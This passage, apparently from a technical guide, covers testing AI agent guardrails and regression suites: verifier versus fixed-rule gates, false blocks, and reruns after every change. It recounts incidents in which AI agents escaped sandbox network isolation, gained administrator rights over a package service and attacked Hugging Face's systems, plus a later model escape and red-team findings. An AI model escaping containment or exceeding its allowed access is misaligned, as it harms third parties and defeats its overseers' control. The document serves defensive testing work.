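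The gates look up facts in a database, whereas Sah and colleagues' verifier is a small language model that judges its own agent's proposals. Hashemi Rad and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same tasks with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both approaches made attacks succeed less often, by about the same amount, but they affected legitimate requests very differently.

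| Control | Legitimate tasks completed | Legitimate data-changing calls blocked, by model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | None |
| Fixed rules | 95.6% | 0% to 5.9% |
| Language model as verifier | 85.9% | 18.4% to 38.3% |

Some of the blocked calls broke a rule even though the customer's request was legitimate. Without a control, the three open models sometimes broke the shop's policy while handling such requests. The fixed rules prevented this, which helps explain how they could raise completion.

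Fixed rules can still block legitimate work. In one banking test, Yu and colleagues' gate allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. It blocked every call to pay an attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

They check for bad rules before deployment with little effort by replaying recorded runs in which the agent completed its task without a gate, and noting which calls each rule would have refused. One rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed. A high count suggests that a rule is bad but doesn't prove it, since an agent can complete a task while breaking a good rule. The replay resembles AgentCore's LogOnlyDecisionFlips metric, but it counts only calls from runs known to have succeeded.

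A control that blocks very often can look effective but stop too much legitimate work to be worth using. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a gate, run by a small model, that cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs but intervened on 78% of all calls. In a set of office tasks where no attack succeeded with or without the gate, it reduced task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of agents that act in physical settings, found that higher false-block rates were closely linked to lower task completion. Agents completed 61.9% of safe tasks with no guardrail, 59.2% with one that rarely raised false alarms, and 45.2% with one that wrongly flagged 27% of harmless instructions.

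A control might avoid some of this loss by replacing a forbidden call with a permitted one. Dantas and colleagues contrast the verifier study with Agent-C, a system that does this while the model is still writing the call. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Dantas and colleagues suggest that the substitution explains the gain. It may help, but Reddy and colleagues' gates, which only reject a call and give a reason, also raised success. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence on both the verifier and Agent-C's kind of enforcement at their lowest level of certainty.

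A company can measure a control's effect on its own agent by running the same tasks with the control on and off and comparing the results task by task. Averages alone can hide changes that offset each other. *OSGuard* (2026) reports a test of agents that operate a computer, in which a guardrail left the safe success rate at 62.2% because it turned one unsafe run into a safe success and halted another run that would have succeeded safely.

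## Repeating the tests after every change

A block rate describes only the configuration that was tested. Within a week, the company in the running example might switch its coding agent to a newer model, connect another tool and add a host to the proxy's list. Any of these changes could reopen a route that was closed during testing. Software teams handle this problem with a regression suite, a fixed set of tests they rerun after every change to catch anything that has stopped working.

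### Why a passed test expires

Some changes affect the controls directly. Someone might add an overly broad entry to the host list to fix a failed build, or put the rule in log-only mode while looking into a complaint. A new tool can open a route that no rule applies to, as Eisele found when the agent edited files with a tool that the hook didn't cover. An update to the client can change which settings it reads. An administrator might also give the agent's machine a second internet connection that bypasses the proxy, which would let the upload out even though every rule on the proxy still worked.

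The company doesn't make all of these changes itself. Copilot refetches its policy every hour, and xAI changed what Grok Build uploaded without anyone installing an update. A company that reruns its tests only after its own changes will miss changes like these, so it also needs to run the tests on a schedule.

Changing the model or its prompt doesn't change the proxy, but it can greatly change the requests the proxy receives. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task). Research evaluations normally use much lighter prompts. A company that trims its system prompt to save money could therefore see a sudden rise in attempts at forbidden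 actions.

OpenAI attributes many accidental gaps to human error, to seemingly unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks, and to people who don't realise that a change matters for security. It is therefore risky to rerun only the tests that a change seems to affect.

### What goes into a regression suite

Arpashree's *How to Validate AI Agent Guardrails in Production* gives unusually detailed guidance on such a suite. The article comes from Akto, which sells guardrails and a gateway for agents, and it describes a procedure but reports no results from using it. The suite has four kinds of test case, which might look like this in the running example.

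| Kind of case | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden attempt | Upload a fake credentials file to an unlisted host that the company owns | The host receives nothing, and the proxy's log shows the denial |
| Legitimate task | Send the same file to the company's code server | The file arrives |
| Boundary case | Ask the agent to write a page explaining the rule against uploads | The agent writes the page, and no guardrail stops it |
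| Past failure | Repeat an upload that got through last month | The host receives nothing, and the matching legitimate upload still works |

The team writes down each expected result and the release thresholds before the run. Otherwise, the team can easily decide that a disappointing number is acceptable after seeing it.

Past failures make especially useful tests because they are known to happen. Arpashree recommends saving every confirmed incident and every confirmed false block as a test case, and testing close variants too. After incidents with a long-running model led OpenAI to pause the model's internal deployment, the company built evaluations from the failures it had observed. It found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. This is some evidence that old failures make good tests, although it comes from OpenAI itself and concerns a whole safety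 system, including changes to the model.

A suite also needs a rule for halting a release. Arpashree's version requires the release to pass every gate on a list, so a very high block rate can't make up for a failure elsewhere. No critical forbidden action may take effect. The overall rate of successful attacks has to stay below the agreed threshold and can't be higher than in the last accepted run. False blocks, completed tasks and added delay each have a limit. When testers interrupt the guardrail service, the control has to fail open or closed as its settings specify. If some tests crash or time out, the team has no result and can't use the run to approve a release.

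Managers will sometimes want to release anyway. Arpashree allows this if someone records the exception's owner, reason and expiry date. The expiry date matters because people can forget an exception and leave it in place, as they can with a log-only trial.

The halting rule can also log a failure without stopping the release. Arpashree warns that starting a test run doesn't stop a release unless the team has set up its release process to wait for the result and act on it. To check, the company could submit a change it knows will fail the suite and see whether the release goes ahead.

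The suite needs a similar check, in which the tester switches off the control in an isolated copy of the system and confirms that the suite fails. If it still passes with the proxy in log-only mode, the test upload may be going to a dead host, or a permission rule may be stopping the command before it reaches the proxy. Arpashree considers this the most dangerous kind of result, since the team would go on trusting a suite that never reached the control.

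Under the guidance, teams should treat the results as a new baseline whenever a component changes, but also compare each run with the last accepted one. It is hard to do both, because a team usually reruns the suite after something has changed. Where possible, teams can change one component at a time, so that a different result has one likely cause. If the model, the policy and the client all change on the same day, the fixed thresholds still apply, but the team won't know which change made the false blocks double.

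### One run or many

After each change, a fixed tool call tested against a fixed rule needs only one run per combination of rule, tool and place, because more runs add almost no evidence.

Running each test once assumes that the control behaves the same way every time. A guardrail that uses a model to judge content may judge the same content differently on another run, and a control that works on a quiet system may time out on a busy one. Tests of such controls need to be repeated at a realistic load. A changed rule can also take a few seconds to reach its enforcement point, so a test that fails immediately after the change is worth repeating once.

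Any test that depends on the model's choices needs many runs. Suppose the agent reads the misleading setup notes in every run but attempts the forbidden upload in only one of every 50. In ten runs, there is an 82% chance that it never tries. The suite would then pass even though the proxy had received no request. The company would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt.

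Running a live model is an expensive way to test a proxy. It is better to test the proxy with fixed calls and keep the model for what those calls can't measure, such as how often it attempts the upload and whether it finds another route when the first one fails. Arpashree suggests running a small set of high-priority tests before each release and a broader set on a schedule. The fixed calls fit easily into the pre-release set, and most live-model runs belong in the broader one.

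The team should decide in advance how many times to run each case, with more runs for severe or variable cases, and keep those numbers the same after every change. This removes the temptation to rerun a failed case until it passes.

### The repair before the Hugging Face intrusion

A repaired control can fail quickly, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its models got around the network isolation of a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox beforehand. OpenAI published it in August with a technical report that gives a detailed timeline.

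The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had internet access. By 26 May, agents in training runs had used it to get online. An internal team noticed, but the company did not yet understand what this meant for containment. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

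Heavy use by the agents brought the service down on 4 July. After finding that agents had gained administrator rights over it, responders took it offline, removed a credential that many agents shared and blocked the known route to those rights. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than 48 hours after the rebuild, agents reached an outside website. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July.

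The repair at first blocked what the responders meant it to block, since attempts on 9 July to regain administrator rights failed. A regression test for that flaw would probably have passed on 8 July, even though agents were already on the internet. The company needed to test the broader requirement that nothing in the sandbox could reach the internet by any route. OpenAI calls such a requirement an invariant, a property that should stay true whatever else changes.

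Three failed attempts were very weak evidence that this invariant held. Even if they had been a random sample, they would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. They also can't show how well the service would withstand a determined search, which it soon faced. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident with METR, found that on 8 July OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents, some of them running a highly persistent internal model. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

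A good regression suite might not have prevented this, because the agents combined unknown flaws in the package service, and a fixed list of tests covers only what somebody has thought of. But the internet access in May was a failure of the same general kind. If the team had saved it as a test case and tried variations on it before restarting the evaluations, they would have been more likely to find the remaining route. Supervised probing by the models that were about to use the sandbox would have been even more likely to find it.

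OpenAI similarly concluded that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." It recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to try to break the properties they rely on.

### OpenAI's remedies and the later evidence

In August, OpenAI listed several forms of repeated testing among its remedies. It was developing tools that use its own models to regularly test the security of its research environments. It was also adding automated probers, which keep checking whether controls are working, and deception-based tripwires, which raise an alert when an agent touches a planted decoy. The first rounds of red teaming by agents used the company's existing security processes, and OpenAI was working to make the red teaming continuous and more autonomous.

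These remedies deal with different failures. A prober can quickly find a rule that someone has switched off, but it will probably miss a route that nobody has thought of. Red-team agents have a better chance of finding that route. A tripwire can reveal that an agent has got through, but only after the block has failed.

In August these were mostly commitments, and the first evidence after that was discouraging. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that on 20 September a model in training got around its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. It was the first such case OpenAI had disclosed since announcing improvements to its sandboxes on 18 August. The company acknowledged a gap in its controls and paused training of its most advanced models until it had validated the fix and done more red teaming. In July, by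 contrast, evaluations had resumed the day after the rebuild.

Detection was much faster in September than in July. In July, 11 days passed between the renewed internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. In September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. An automatic shutdown is a control, so it belongs in the regression suite. A tester can start a harmless run, trigger a fake alert and check that the run stops.

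In October, OpenAI published results from its red teaming. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) describes teams of agents that used hundreds of billions of tokens to search the company's training infrastructure for weaknesses and found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service that offered limited internet access. OpenAI responded with patches, tighter network restrictions and more monitoring, and worked with the maintainers of several open-source projects to fix flaws in their software.

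OpenAI had told these agents to look for weaknesses and gave some of them source code and technical documents. The findings therefore show what a well-informed searcher could do, and can't be used to estimate how often an agent on an ordinary task would get out. They are good evidence that this kind of testing finds flaws that earlier validation missed, but they don't show whether the patched controls are much stronger. A second search by equally capable agents with the same budget would help to settle that, especially if they found fewer flaws or took much longer to find them.

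OpenAI's 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, also describes moving training and evaluation into offline environments. This should make retesting easier because the team will have fewer services with internet access to check after each change.

### When the model improves and the sandbox does not

A better-behaved model can make a company's controls seem to have improved. For example, in Anthropic's simulation of one of its cybersecurity exercises, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to take a severely harmful action much less often than Mythos 5.

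That difference describes the models' behaviour and is not evidence that any sandbox became harder to escape. A tester who sends the same tool calls through a sandbox before and after a change of model should get the same results.

Suppose the company in the running example changes models, and the agent's attempts at forbidden uploads fall from 40 a month to three. If the proxy is in log-only mode, all three files still reach the unlisted host. The company may think its controls have improved, and then lose most of the reduction when it moves some of the work to a cheaper model.

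The low rate also makes the new model less useful for testing the controls, since a whole month of work produces only three attempts.

After changing models, the company should report how often the agent attempted a forbidden action separately from the share of attempts the control stopped. It can measure the second figure with a fixed set of forbidden calls, even if the new model never attempts one.

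### Stale suites, tuned controls and false alarms

A fixed suite gradually goes out of date as the company adds tools and models learn new ways around obstacles. The controls may keep passing for years while the team learns less and less from the results. Arpashree's solution is to keep the fixed set for comparisons while continuing to add cases from red teaming and incidents. Outsiders can help too. OpenAI describes AISI's testing of its safeguards against biological misuse as an ongoing collaboration that isn't tied to a single product launch. Those safeguards are different from an agent's network rules, but a company could use the same arrangement for both.

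Teams can also tune a control to pass the tests without improving it. For example, a developer could get a failing upload test to pass by adding the company's test server to a list of blocked hosts. The test would keep passing even if the list of permitted hosts had never loaded and every other address was open.

The usual protection is to hold some tests back from the people who maintain the controls, as NSS Labs and MITRE do with vendors. In the running example, someone outside the team could register a new test hostname for each round. A held-out test loses much of its value once the team has seen it fail and fixed the problem. The team can then add it to the regression suite, and someone has to write a replacement.

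Knowing the details of a past incident can lead to a milder form of tuning. OpenAI reports that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. During the investigation, however, OpenAI specifically improved the ability of its monitoring of past runs to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current system benefited from that work, the result is good evidence that it would catch the same incident again, but weaker evidence that it would catch a new one.

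Testing a rule against deletion on a live system may delete something real if the rule fails. Arpashree recommends using an isolated copy with fake data and mock tools for destructive tests, bypass attempts and deliberate failures. Only approved, harmless checks should run in production, with a rate limit, a named owner and an agreed stopping point. Some production checks are still necessary because the copy may differ from the real system. For example, a proxy might enforce its rules in the copy but be in log-only mode in production.

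Frequent tests can also produce so many alerts that staff stop taking them seriously. After OpenAI's alert on 27 June, responders correctly identified the source as an evaluation, and the run continued even though its agents were doing something they shouldn't. Staff who see test alerts every day may be even quicker to accept that explanation.

Alerts are best left on during tests, so that the tests also check whether the alerts work. Arpashree's procedure gives each forbidden test call a unique identifier, which the tester uses to match the control's decision with the tool's log. Security staff could use the same identifier to match an alert to a scheduled test, and investigate any alert without an identifier.
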